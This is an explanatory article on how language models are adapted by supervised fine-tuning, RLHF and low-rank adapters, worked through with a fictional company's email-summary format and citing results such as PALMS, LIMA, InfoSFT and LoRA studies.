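# Fine-tuning and learning from human feedback: how language models are adapted to specific tasks

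## Background: language models, prompts and further training

A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next fragment of text is, given the text so far. It generates text by adding one fragment after another. Developers first train the model on a huge, general collection of text, a stage called pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data or feedback, usually to improve the model's performance on a particular task. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of fine-tuning, people judge the model's outputs, and training makes the kinds of output they prefer more likely. OpenAI used RLHF to build ChatGPT. Developers have since made RLHF part of a longer sequence of training stages, which Lambert (2026) calls post-training in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

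Take an imaginary company that wants short summaries of its customer emails. Its house format has two labelled lines, Problem and Request, and a limit of 25 words in all. One morning this email arrives:

> Hello, I ordered a kettle on 3 March (order 4471). It arrived on Friday with a cracked lid, just like the first one you sent me. I don't want a third. Please refund my card and let me know if I have to post this one back. Dana

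Here are three candidate summaries.

- Summary A: "Problem: The kettle in order 4471 arrived with a cracked lid, and so did the one before it."
- Summary B: "Problem: The customer ordered a kettle on 3 March under order number 4471, and it arrived on Friday with a cracked lid, which is the same fault that the first kettle had. Request: The customer does not want another kettle, would like a refund to the card, and asks whether the faulty kettle has to go back."
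- Summary C: "Problem: Kettle, order 4471, arrived with cracked lid; second time. Request: Refund to card; asks whether to return kettle."

Summary A is true and short, but it leaves out what Dana wants, so the support desk can't act on it. Summary B gets everything right but takes 57 words, more than twice the 25-word limit. Summary C is the one the company wants. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people rate summaries separately on coverage (how much of the important information is there), accuracy (whether the source supports each statement), coherence and overall quality. By these measures, A is accurate but has poor coverage. B does well on both, and its only fault is length, but the right length depends on how the reader wants to trade brevity against coverage. Neither the email nor general English usage implies a limit of 25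 words, so the company has to convey that preference somehow.

### Tokens, weights and probabilities

Before a model can process the email, software splits it into tokens, the units that the model reads and writes. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) describes the scheme for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The scheme starts with the 256 possible values of a byte and adds frequent sequences as tokens, up to a vocabulary of 50,257. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare surname is split into several. Because single bytes remain available as tokens, the model can handle any string.

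At each position the model outputs one probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these add up to 1. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

Suppose the model's input is Dana's email followed by an unfinished summary that ends with "Request:". The model gives "Refund" a probability of 0.20 as the next word. After "Refund", it gives "to" a probability of 0.50, and after "Refund to", it gives "card" 0.90. This example uses made-up numbers and counts each word as one token. The continuation "Refund to card" has probability 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.90 = 0.09. To generate text, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the input, and runs the model again for the next one.

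The model computes the probabilities from the input tokens in a long calculation, and the weights are the adjustable numbers in that calculation. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights. A year later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion. What the model does with an email depends on many weights at once, and no single weight holds a rule such as "put the request on the second line". Developers therefore adjust the weights with an automatic procedure rather than by hand.

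### Loss and the gradient step

That procedure needs a measure of how badly the model is doing, called the loss. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the example, if the true continuation is "Refund to card", the losses for the three tokens are 1.61, 0.69 and 0.11, which add up to 2.41. The total would be zero if the model had given each of these tokens a probability of 1.

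The gradient records, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A gradient step then moves all the weights a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. Howard and Ruder (2018), in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, write the standard rule as

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta \cdot \nabla_\theta J(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $J$ for the loss, $\nabla_\theta J$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. With a learning rate of 0.01, a weight of 0.80 whose gradient is 3 moves to 0.77. Training repeats this many times, on a fresh batch of text each time.

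Pretraining and fine-tuning both work by gradient steps, but they differ in the data, the starting point (random weights for pretraining, trained weights for fine-tuning) and usually the size of the steps. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues pretrained the first GPT model with a peak learning rate of 0.00025 and used a quarter of that for most fine-tuning tasks. Three passes over the data were generally enough for fine-tuning. The steps are smaller because overly aggressive fine-tuning wipes out what the model gained from pretraining, as Howard and Ruder warn. They also note that overly cautious fine-tuning is slow and has other problems.

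### Why a good predictor can do a task badly

A base model is a language model that has had only the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token of general text. Even so, it can do some tasks. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes GPT-2's abilities to demonstrations of tasks in its training data, which was 40 GB of text from 8 million web pages. For instance, some pages quote a French sentence and then translate it, and a model has to learn some translation to predict those pages well.

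But a likely continuation isn't always a useful answer. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly produces George W. Bush, then carries on with the governor of Florida, an executive order, an internet gambling law and some remarks about the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model that has been through post-training, answers in two sentences and stops. The base model's rambling is roughly consistent with its training, since plenty of web pages ramble in this way. Dana's email could likewise continue with a reply from the shop or another customer's complaint, and a two-line summary is only one of many possibilities. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token on a web page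 is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

Training on good summaries instead of web pages helps a lot, but Stiennon and colleagues point out that a mismatch remains, because the loss treats important and unimportant errors alike. In the earlier example, the model gave "Refund" a probability of 0.20 as the token after "Request:". The other 0.80 might be on "Reimbursement", which would be harmless, or on "Replacement", which Dana refused. The loss on that token is 1.61 in both cases, since it depends only on the probability of "Refund".

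They name two further causes. Likelihood training pushes the model to give probability to every human example, including the careless ones. The model also trains by predicting each token after text that a person wrote, but in use it continues its own output, so an early mistake can lead it into text unlike anything it trained on.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

The company can get better summaries from a given model by changing either the prompt, which is the text the model receives before it starts to write, or the model's weights.

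Brown and colleagues sort prompts by how many worked examples they contain. A zero-shot prompt has only an instruction ("Summarise this email in two lines, Problem and Request, using at most 25 words"). A one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt adds several, typically 10 to 100 in their experiments because GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. The model's weights don't change, so it doesn't retain what it picked up from the examples for later prompts that leave them out.

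Examples in the prompt help. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score was the highest at the time for systems that answered without looking anything up, including fine-tuned models. GPT-3 did much worse on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another. Brown and colleagues also left open whether a model really learns a new task from its prompt or only recognises one from its pretraining. This question matters less for a house format, since the company only needs the right output.

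Prompting can also produce text that is fluent but inaccurate. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a test in which researchers had a 774-million-weight version of GPT-2 summarise articles by adding "TL;DR:" to the end of each one. They judged only 6 of 30 news summaries accurate. The sample is small and the model is tiny by current standards, so the figure is a poor guide to what a prompt can achieve today.

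Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The company collects emails with their correct summaries, runs gradient steps on them, and gets a new version of the model that tends to use the house format even when the prompt contains no examples. Brown and colleagues (2020) wrote that fine-tuning usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each task. They considered strong benchmark results its main advantage. Besides the need for so much data, the drawbacks they listed were that the model may do poorly on inputs unlike its training set and may learn accidental patterns. If nearly every kettle complaint in the company's examples ended in a refund, the model could learn to write "Refund" whenever an email mentions a kettle.

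Fine-tuning can need far less data than those numbers suggest. Howard and Ruder fine-tuned a pretrained model to sort film reviews into positive and negative. With 100 labelled reviews, it matched a model trained from scratch on ten times as many. When it also trained on 50,000 unlabelled reviews, it matched one trained from scratch on a hundred times as many labelled reviews. Choosing between two labels is much easier than writing a summary, so 100 emails may not be enough for the company.

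### Demonstrations, comparisons and scores

Fine-tuning needs some signal about what counts as a good output. The signal can be a demonstration, a comparison or a score. A demonstration is an example answer for the model to imitate. For example, an employee reads Dana's email and writes summary C, and training raises the probability of C's tokens. In a comparison, a labeller (someone paid to write demonstrations or judge outputs) picks the best of two or more outputs for the same email, say C over A. A score is a number given to a single output. It may come from another model that has learned to predict labellers' choices, or from an automatic grader. A short program could reject A and B by checking that both labels are present and counting the words. But it would also pass a summary whose second line read "Request: Replacement kettle", even if Dana had asked for something else.

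People can only write demonstrations of tasks they can do. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate, such as the movements of a simulated robot with many joints and a body very unlike a human's. They asked people for comparisons rather than numerical ratings, because comparisons were easier to give in some domains and just as useful for learning what people preferred.

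Demonstrations and comparisons also differ in timing. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) treats them as separate ways for a person to communicate an intention. The demonstrations exist before training starts, while the comparisons are made during training and concern the system's own behaviour, so they can pick out mistakes the system actually makes. Used as a demonstration, summary C doesn't show that leaving out the request is a fault, but a labeller who prefers C to A provides some evidence that it is. Lambert similarly contrasts training on demonstrations, which adjusts the model token by token towards one particular answer, with RLHF, which works on whole responses and also gives the model information about what to avoid.

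The weakness of a comparison is that it contains little information. If a labeller prefers C to B, the record shows the choice but not the reason. The labeller might have preferred C for its length or its wording, and it takes many comparisons to separate the effects of the two.

### A short history

Two lines of research led to the current methods. The first was about reusing language models. Howard and Ruder credit Dai and Le with first proposing to fine-tune a language model, in 2015, but that approach needed millions of documents from the task's field. In January 2018, Howard and Ruder showed that pretraining on general Wikipedia text could replace those documents. Later that year, the first GPT model, pretrained on some 7,000 unpublished books and then fine-tuned separately for each task, beat the best earlier results on 9 of 12 tasks. Most of the tasks involved choosing a label or an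 answer from a list, not writing. GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020 showed how well larger models could perform tasks with a prompt alone.

The other line of research began with games and simulated robots. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had people compare video clips one or two seconds long, trained a network to predict their choices, and used its predictions as the reward for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and is trained to favour those that score well. About an hour of human judgements was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2019 with GPT-2, and Stiennon and colleagues used it for summaries of Reddit posts in 2020. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues extended it to all kinds of instructions from customers, which produced InstructGPT. ChatGPT followed later that year, trained in nearly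 the same way. Since 2024 much of the growth has been in reinforcement learning on scores from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. DeepSeek R1, the model that made this approach famous, took 147,000 hours of processor time for its reinforcement learning, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining the underlying model. Lambert reports that the share of computing used for such training has grown considerably since.

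## Supervised fine-tuning: training on example answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on demonstrations. In the company's case, these are emails paired with the summaries it wants. SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, except that only some of the tokens count towards it.

### Preparing the examples

Each training example pairs a prompt (here, the instruction and an email) with the answer the model should give. The prompts should resemble the ones the model will get in use, including the awkward ones. Employees can write the answers, or the company can take them from old records. It can also find a prompt that makes a large, expensive model write good summaries, keep the best outputs, and train a smaller model on them.

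In its guide to supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI sets a minimum of 10 examples and recommends starting with 50 well-written ones. If those improve the results, more may help further, but if they make no difference, the company advises rethinking the task or the prompt before adding data. OpenAI is now winding down its fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users, but the same steps apply to models that people train on their own machines.

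Some examples have to stay out of training. Suppose the company has 300 emails with summaries. It might train on 200, use 50 to choose between versions of the model (the validation set), and keep the last 50 for a final test. All three groups should have a similar mix of complaints, questions and orders, or the test will measure the wrong thing.

### The loss on an answer

The software joins each prompt and answer into one sequence of tokens, with markers that show where the answer begins and ends. The loss for the pair is

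$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ are the tokens of the example answer, and $y_{<t}$ stands for the answer tokens before position $t$. As in pretraining, each token's loss is the negative logarithm of its probability, given everything before it.

Suppose a customer wants a new lid for a kettle, and the example answer is "Send new lid". The answer has four tokens, including the marker that ends it. The probabilities are again invented.

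| Answer token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Send | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| new | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| lid | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| end marker | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| **Total** | | **2.41** |

The mean loss per token is 2.41 / 4 = 0.60. "Refund to card" in the previous section had the same total loss, because its probabilities also multiply to 0.09, but it had only three tokens, so its mean was 0.80. The mean is more useful than the total for comparing answers of different lengths.

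More than half of the total comes from "lid", and this token also has the most influence on the weights. The model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each score as the token's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the token in the example and 0 for every other token. For "lid" that gives 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, so the gradient step pushes its score up strongly. If "kettle" had a probability of 0.60 at that position, its derivative would be 0.60 and its score would go down. The derivative for the end marker is only −0.10, because the model already predicts it well, and such tokens have little effect on training.

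The sum leaves out the prompt. Lambert calls this prompt masking, and it trains the model to write responses without also training it to write users' messages. Dana's email has 48 words and summary C has 19, so without masking, most of the loss would come from predicting the email. In a conversation with several turns, developers choose whether to count only the final reply or all of the model's replies.

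Training on the end marker teaches the model to stop. In an exercise Lambert describes, a small base model, OLMo 2 1B, learns to give concise replies and then stop after only a few hundred gradient steps on human-written answers.

### Epochs, learning rate and overfitting

An epoch is one pass through all the training examples. With 200 emails and batches of 10, the company takes 20 gradient steps per epoch.

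The learning rate is usually 10 to 100 times smaller in SFT than in pretraining, according to Lambert. OLMo 2 used a peak of 0.0003 in pretraining and 0.00001 in SFT. Smaller steps suit SFT because the datasets and batches are small and the pretrained model is already a good starting point. The best rate also depends on the set-up. Olmo 3 used 0.00005 to 0.00008, partly because its software packs several examples into each sequence, which makes the effective batch larger and the gradient less noisy, so training can use larger steps. Teams usually try several learning rates and keep the model that does best on held-out tests.

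Overfitting happens when a model memorises its training examples instead of learning a pattern that carries over to new ones. Suppose the mean loss on the 200 training emails falls from 0.50 after one epoch to 0.30 after two and 0.12 after three, while the loss on the validation emails falls from 0.55 to 0.45 and then rises to 0.58. The third epoch has made the model better at reproducing the training summaries but worse at predicting new ones. The company should go back to the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from the end of the second epoch. OpenAI's platform saves a checkpoint after every epoch for this purpose.

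Validation loss is only a rough guide to quality, because a model that writes good summaries in different words from the employee's can still have a high loss. The last step is therefore to have the chosen model summarize the 50 test emails, and to check the summaries for the labels, the word limit, coverage and accuracy. The company should run the same test on the original model, using the best prompt it can find. OpenAI recommends setting up this evaluation before spending anything on fine-tuning, because otherwise the company can't reliably tell whether fine-tuning helped.

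### PALMS: changing a model's answers with 80 examples

An early experiment at OpenAI showed that supervised fine-tuning can work with very little data. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), Solaiman and Dennison tried to make GPT-3 answer sensitive questions in line with a chosen set of values. They picked eight categories, including health, relationships, political opinion and terrorism, and wrote a position on each. Their position on human characteristics, for example, was that the model should treat beauty and likeability as subjective.

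They then wrote 80 questions. Seventy were on broad subjects such as history, science and government policy, and ten targeted categories where the model had done badly. A professional writer answered each question in 40 to 340 words. In an earlier attempt, one of the researchers had written the answers, and the resulting model wrote no better than its examples.

Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, for two epochs each. The largest model took only 40 gradient steps, with four examples in each batch. Its learning rate was 0.000002, compared with 0.00002 for the smallest model. They gave prompt tokens a tenth of the weight of answer tokens in the loss, rather than masking the prompt completely.

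To check whether any well-written text would have improved the answers, they fine-tuned a control set of models on 100 snippets from books and Wikipedia, with similar lengths but no particular stance. They asked all the models 40 test questions and collected three answers to each. Three raters scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written position, without knowing which model had produced it. An automatic tool called Perspective API estimated how toxic a reader would find each answer.

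The fine-tuned models were rated higher than the base and control models, and the improvement grew with model size. For the largest model, the average rating rose from 2.55 to 4.35 on human characteristics and from 3.20 to 4.56 on health, but only from 3.26 to 3.47 on terrorism. Toxicity was highest in the largest base model and lowest in the largest fine-tuned one, with the control models in between. When asked how to treat cancer, the 175-billion-weight base model recommended a change of diet and disparaged oncologists' training. After fine-tuning, it advised seeing a doctor and listed the standard treatments.

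Memorised answers don't explain this result, since 34 of the 40 test questions had no close counterpart in the training set. Solaiman and Dennison speculate that the examples steer the model towards similar text in its pretraining data. In small trials with the largest model, punctuation, answer length and success at answering the question mostly levelled off at around 60 examples. They couldn't test whether putting 80 examples in a prompt would have worked as well, because that many didn't fit in GPT-3's prompt.

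Other abilities changed little. On 18 tests of skills such as arithmetic, trivia and word puzzles, 11 scores were within one percentage point of the base model's in the raw results (the paper's summary counts 12). The largest drop was about two points, in six-digit addition.

The side effects on bias were harder to predict. Solaiman and Dennison had the models complete phrases about people of different genders, religions and races, and looked for the most common descriptive word for each group. The fine-tuned models generally used more neutral words, but some introduced new biases. The top word was "tomboy" for women in one model, "intelligence" for Jewish people in another, and "heterosexual" for Muslims in the largest model.

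Solaiman and Dennison say that they wrote the positions from a US perspective, influenced by US law and industry priorities, and that the result won't suit every culture. The raters measured agreement with those positions, so their scores are good evidence that 80 examples can move a model in a chosen direction, but they don't show whether that direction was right.

### From one task to many

A model fine-tuned on a single task, such as summarising, can lower its loss by always doing that task, whatever the prompt asks for. Instruction tuning avoids this by applying the same loss to many tasks at once. FLAN, from Google, and T0, from the BigScience research collaboration, made the approach well known in 2021. Each project took existing datasets for tasks such as summarising, answering questions and judging the tone of a review, rewrote the examples as instructions with answers, and trained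 one model on the mixture. It then tested the model on kinds of task left out of the training data.

In such a mixture, one passage may come with a request for a summary and a similar one with a request for a translation, so the model has to use the instruction to predict the answers. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) describes these broad mixtures as a way to improve instruction following and performance on new tasks and domains. InstructGPT used example answers to the varied requests that customers actually made.

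An instruction-tuned model can already write a summary on request, so the company's own examples mostly have to teach it the house format.

### How many examples are enough?

The best-known argument for small datasets comes from LIMA, a 2023 study in which Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-weight LLaMA model on 1,000 prompt-and-answer pairs. According to *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), 750 pairs came from sources such as Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and people prepared the other 250 by hand. The model improved greatly without any reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues hypothesised that a model gets almost all of its knowledge from pretraining, so a little instruction data is enough to get good answers from it. This became known as the superficial alignment hypothesis.

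*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) replaces the vague term "superficial" with a measurable quantity, the length of the shortest program that can reach a given score on a task using the pretrained model. For mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following, programs of a few kilobytes could adapt a model to strong performance. A kilobyte is only about eight copies of summary C. After pretraining alone, however, strong performance often required megabytes or gigabytes, and post-training reduced this to less than a kilobyte. A small dataset may therefore be enough to adapt a post-trained model but far too small to adapt a base model.

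Experience at larger scale also narrows where the LIMA claim applies. Lambert says that small, focused datasets can work well for chat that doesn't involve harder skills such as mathematics and code. Soon after ChatGPT came out, sets of only 10,000 human-written examples were state of the art, but large sets of model-written examples now work best on most tasks. Lambert estimates that a model needs about a million prompts to be ready for excellent later training, with quickly diminishing returns beyond that.

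Becker and colleagues fine-tuned the same 4-billion-weight base model on 3,468 human-written conversations and, separately, on the much larger Tülu 3 mixture. On a test of obeying checkable instructions, such as a required format, the model trained on the larger set scored 71.7%, compared with 57.5% for the other. On grade-school mathematics it scored slightly lower, 80.7% compared with 83.6%. When the models wrote short biographies, only about a third of the claims proved correct with either dataset. The larger dataset clearly didn't help with everything, but the two also differ in content, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

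Quality and repetition matter too. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) lists several studies in which discarding a large part of an instruction dataset with automatic filters improved the results. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a more surprising result for training on long worked solutions. For a fixed number of gradient steps, many epochs on a small set gave much better results than fewer epochs on a large one, even though the model was memorising its examples. Nobody has a good explanation yet. For this kind of data, at least, memorisation doesn't always mean poor performance on new problems, which is another reason to choose checkpoints by testing them.

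### Teaching facts

If pretraining supplies the knowledge, fine-tuning on answers that contain unfamiliar facts may be a bad idea. Gekhman and colleagues reported in 2024 that such training makes models hallucinate, or produce fluent but false statements. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reconstructed that experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026).

In one experiment, researchers asked a model simple questions, such as the capital of a country, 20 times each with varying examples in the prompt. A fact counted as known if the model always got it right and as unknown if it never did. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on known facts outside the training set. In the first epoch or two, the model picked up the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the test facts reached 93%. As it learned the unknown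 facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 points. There was no such drop in a run with only known facts.

So the model learned the form of the answers quickly and the facts slowly. By the end of training, it got about 95% of the unknown facts right, but it also got some facts wrong that it had previously got right.

Kaplan and colleagues found that training a model on new facts damages its existing knowledge more when the new facts resemble the old ones. They invented places and assigned them to countries. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes. After training on a million new facts with realistic names, the model's accuracy on real places fell by 39 points. With codes, it fell by at most four. If the cause were simply limited storage capacity, the codes should have done similar harm.

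They also found a remedy, called self-distillation, which adds a penalty to the loss when the model's output probabilities drift from those of an earlier snapshot of itself. This cut the fall from 15 points to about two, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, it reduced the fall from 7.4 points to 1.7.

Becker and colleagues studied false claims in long answers, a different kind of error. They broke the training answers into individual claims, had another model write five questions about each claim, and checked whether the base model could answer them consistently. Then they built three versions of the training set with the same prompts and the same number of refusals. The model already knew all of the factual claims it had to supply itself in one version, half of them in another, and none in the third.

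They asked the resulting models for biographies of 500 people. The model trained only on known claims got 51.8% of its claims right, compared with 39.5% for the model trained on an even mix of known and unfamiliar claims and 39.1% for the one trained only on unfamiliar claims. Making half the training claims unfamiliar thus lowered accuracy about as much as making all of them unfamiliar. Part of the first model's advantage came from declining hard requests. It refused 214 of the 500, against 13 for the model trained on the even mix, and made fewer correct claims overall (2,679 against 4,268).

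Becker and colleagues propose that training on unfamiliar facts rewards the model for answering confidently without any basis. Kaplan and colleagues doubt a similar explanation because their random codes were just as unfamiliar as the realistic names but did almost no harm. The two results are compatible, though. Kaplan and colleagues counted questions that the model used to get right and now gets wrong, while many of Becker and colleagues' errors concern people the model never knew much about. Interference between similar names could cause the first kind of error, and a learned habit of guessing could cause the second.

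A summary should contain only what is in the email. Suppose the employee who summarised Dana's complaint looked up the order and added "under warranty", which nothing in the email supports. A few dozen examples like that would train the model to make up warranty details. The company should delete such additions or put the order record into the prompt. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment on systems that answer from retrieved documents. Removing training answers that departed from the documents made the model more faithful to them. They recommend retrieval or further pretraining over SFT for adding new knowledge to a model.

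### Changing the loss

The ordinary SFT loss gives every token in an answer the same weight. A very unlikely token can then have a large effect on the model, even if it reflects one writer's odd choice of words. One response is to weight each token by the probability the model currently gives it. This reduces the influence of odd tokens, but also of the tokens the model most needs to learn.

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *InfoSFT*, proposed a compromise that gives the most weight to tokens of middling probability. If $q$ is the model's current probability for the token in the example, its weight is

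$$w(q) = q\,\big[\operatorname{logit}(\bar{p}) - \operatorname{logit}(q)\big]_+ \qquad \text{with} \quad \operatorname{logit}(q) = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

The plus sign means that negative values become zero. The constant $\bar{p}$ stands for how confident a good writer would be in a typical token. Sabbaghi and colleagues set it to 0.93, roughly the average probability that models assign to tokens in their own correct answers.

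The formula comes from asking which update brings the model closest to the whole range of answers an expert might give, for a fixed amount of movement away from the starting model. Ideally, training would raise each token to the probability that the expert would give it, and no further. Since that probability is unknown, the average takes its place. Applied to "Send new lid", the three schemes give these weights:

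| Answer token | Probability | Ordinary SFT | Weight by probability | InfoSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.29 |
| new | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| lid | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| end marker | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

Only the relative sizes within a column matter. Weighting by probability gives "lid" the least weight, although the model predicted it worst. InfoSFT gives "lid" almost as much weight as "new" and reduces the weight of the end marker, which the model already predicts well. A token with a probability of 0.01 would get a weight of 0.07, and one above 0.93 would get none.

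Sabbaghi and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight mathematics model on 100,000 worked solutions. Before this training, it scored 52.8% on a standard set of competition problems. The score rose to 53.4% with ordinary SFT, 65.4% with weighting by probability, and 69.7% with InfoSFT. On code, InfoSFT and weighting by probability performed about equally well.

The method does worse when the examples use a format that the starting model is very unlikely to produce. Sabbaghi and colleagues also trained a model on long reasoning traces, which begin with a special marker that the model hardly ever produced. Two epochs of ordinary SFT raised its score on one competition from 43.7% to 52.4%, while InfoSFT reached only 47.5% because it gave the marker almost no weight. On a harder competition, one epoch of ordinary SFT followed by one of InfoSFT gave the best results. Xie and colleagues found a similar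 exception in medicine, where an 8-billion-weight Llama model scored 47.4% after ordinary SFT and 38.6% with weighting by probability. A house format can be just as unfamiliar. If the model almost never starts a summary with "Problem:", the company should begin with the ordinary loss and consider reweighting only once the labels are likely.

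## Which weights are updated: full fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

In full fine-tuning, each gradient step can change every weight in the model. This takes far more memory than running the model, because training also stores a gradient for each weight and usually two running averages, one of past gradients and one of their squares. Adam, the standard optimiser, uses these averages to set the size of each step. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 GB at two bytes per weight. Adam's two averages, at four bytes each, add another 64 GB, which fills an 80 GB processor and leaves no room for the gradients. Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, used eight such processors to fine-tune a model of this size.

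Storage is a problem too. Each fine-tuned version is a complete 16 GB copy of the model, so a company with ten house formats would have to store 160 GB and load a different model for each one.

### How a low-rank adapter works

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A model's weights sit in matrices, or grids of numbers. LoRA replaces a matrix $W$ with

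$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where $B$ is tall and narrow, $A$ is short and wide, and the constant $\gamma$ sets the strength of the addition. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, so together they have 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many.

The rank is the number of independent patterns that the addition can contain. At rank 1, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row, as in this small example:

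$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3&0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0&1\\6&0&2\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Six numbers determine all nine entries, but every row must be a multiple of (3, 0, 1). At rank 8, each row can be any weighted sum of the same eight patterns. LoRA works if fine-tuning doesn't require more varied changes to the weights than that. $B$ starts as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the original model.

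The gradients and running averages now cover only $A$ and $B$, which removes most of the extra memory. In *LoFT*, Tastan, Laskaridis and colleagues (2025) measured 28.50 GB of memory for LoRA on a 7-billion-weight model at rank 16 and 28.15 GB at rank 4. Reducing the rank saves little because the adapter is already a tiny part of the total.

LoRA also needs about a third less computation per step than full fine-tuning, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines. For each matrix, full fine-tuning does three large multiplications: one to compute the output, one to pass the gradient back to earlier layers, and one to find the gradient of $W$. LoRA skips the last one because $W$ doesn't change.

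After training, the company can merge the adapter by computing $W + \gamma BA$ once and saving the result as an ordinary matrix. The merged model runs as fast as the original. The company can instead keep the adapter separate, so that one server holds a single copy of the original model and applies a different adapter to each request. A rank-8 adapter on all the matrices of Llama 3.1 8B has about 22 million numbers and takes up 44 MB, so adapters for ten house formats would add less than half a gigabyte to the shared model.

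### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

In 2024 Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning on mathematics and code. Thinking Machines looked for the conditions under which LoRA does equally well. It trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512, trying a range of learning rates for each setup. For supervised fine-tuning it used the Tülu 3 mixture and OpenThoughts3, a set of reasoning examples. It compared the models by their loss, not by the quality of the answers they generated.

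High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning had nearly the same learning curves. Low-rank adapters followed the same curve at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Thinking Machines attributes this to the adapter running out of capacity. The adapter keeps learning after that point, but each step improves it less.

By a rough calculation, the adapter's capacity shouldn't be a concern for the company. Earlier research cited by Thinking Machines found that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and language datasets typically contain around 1 bit of information per token. If the 200 example summaries average 30 tokens, memorising them all would take about 6,000 bits. A rank-8 adapter on an 8-billion-weight model could store up to 44 million bits. The per-weight and per-token figures are both crude, and the first comes from artificial datasets, but the margin is very large.

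The choice of which matrices get adapters also matters. A language model has attention matrices, which combine information from different tokens, and feed-forward matrices, which process each token separately and contain most of the weights. Hu and colleagues had recommended adapting only the attention matrices. Thinking Machines found that this worked clearly worse than adapting only the feed-forward matrices, even when the number of trained weights was similar. Rank-256 adapters on the attention matrices, with 0.25 billion weights, did worse than rank-128 adapters on the feed-forward matrices, with 0.24 billion. Adapting both kinds was no better than adapting the feed-forward matrices alone.

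Even at high rank, large batches raised LoRA's loss more than full fine-tuning's on a set of 10,000 reasoning examples. Both methods did best with small batches, so this difference may not matter much in practice.

### LoRA needs its own learning rate

In Thinking Machines' experiments, the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A fit across 14 models gave a factor of 9.8, for which Thinking Machines says it has no adequate theory. For runs shorter than about 100 steps, a factor of 15 seemed to work better. Early in training, $B$ is close to zero, so changes to $A$ have almost no effect, and learning speeds up as $B$ grows. The company's two epochs take only 40 steps, so its run would count as short.

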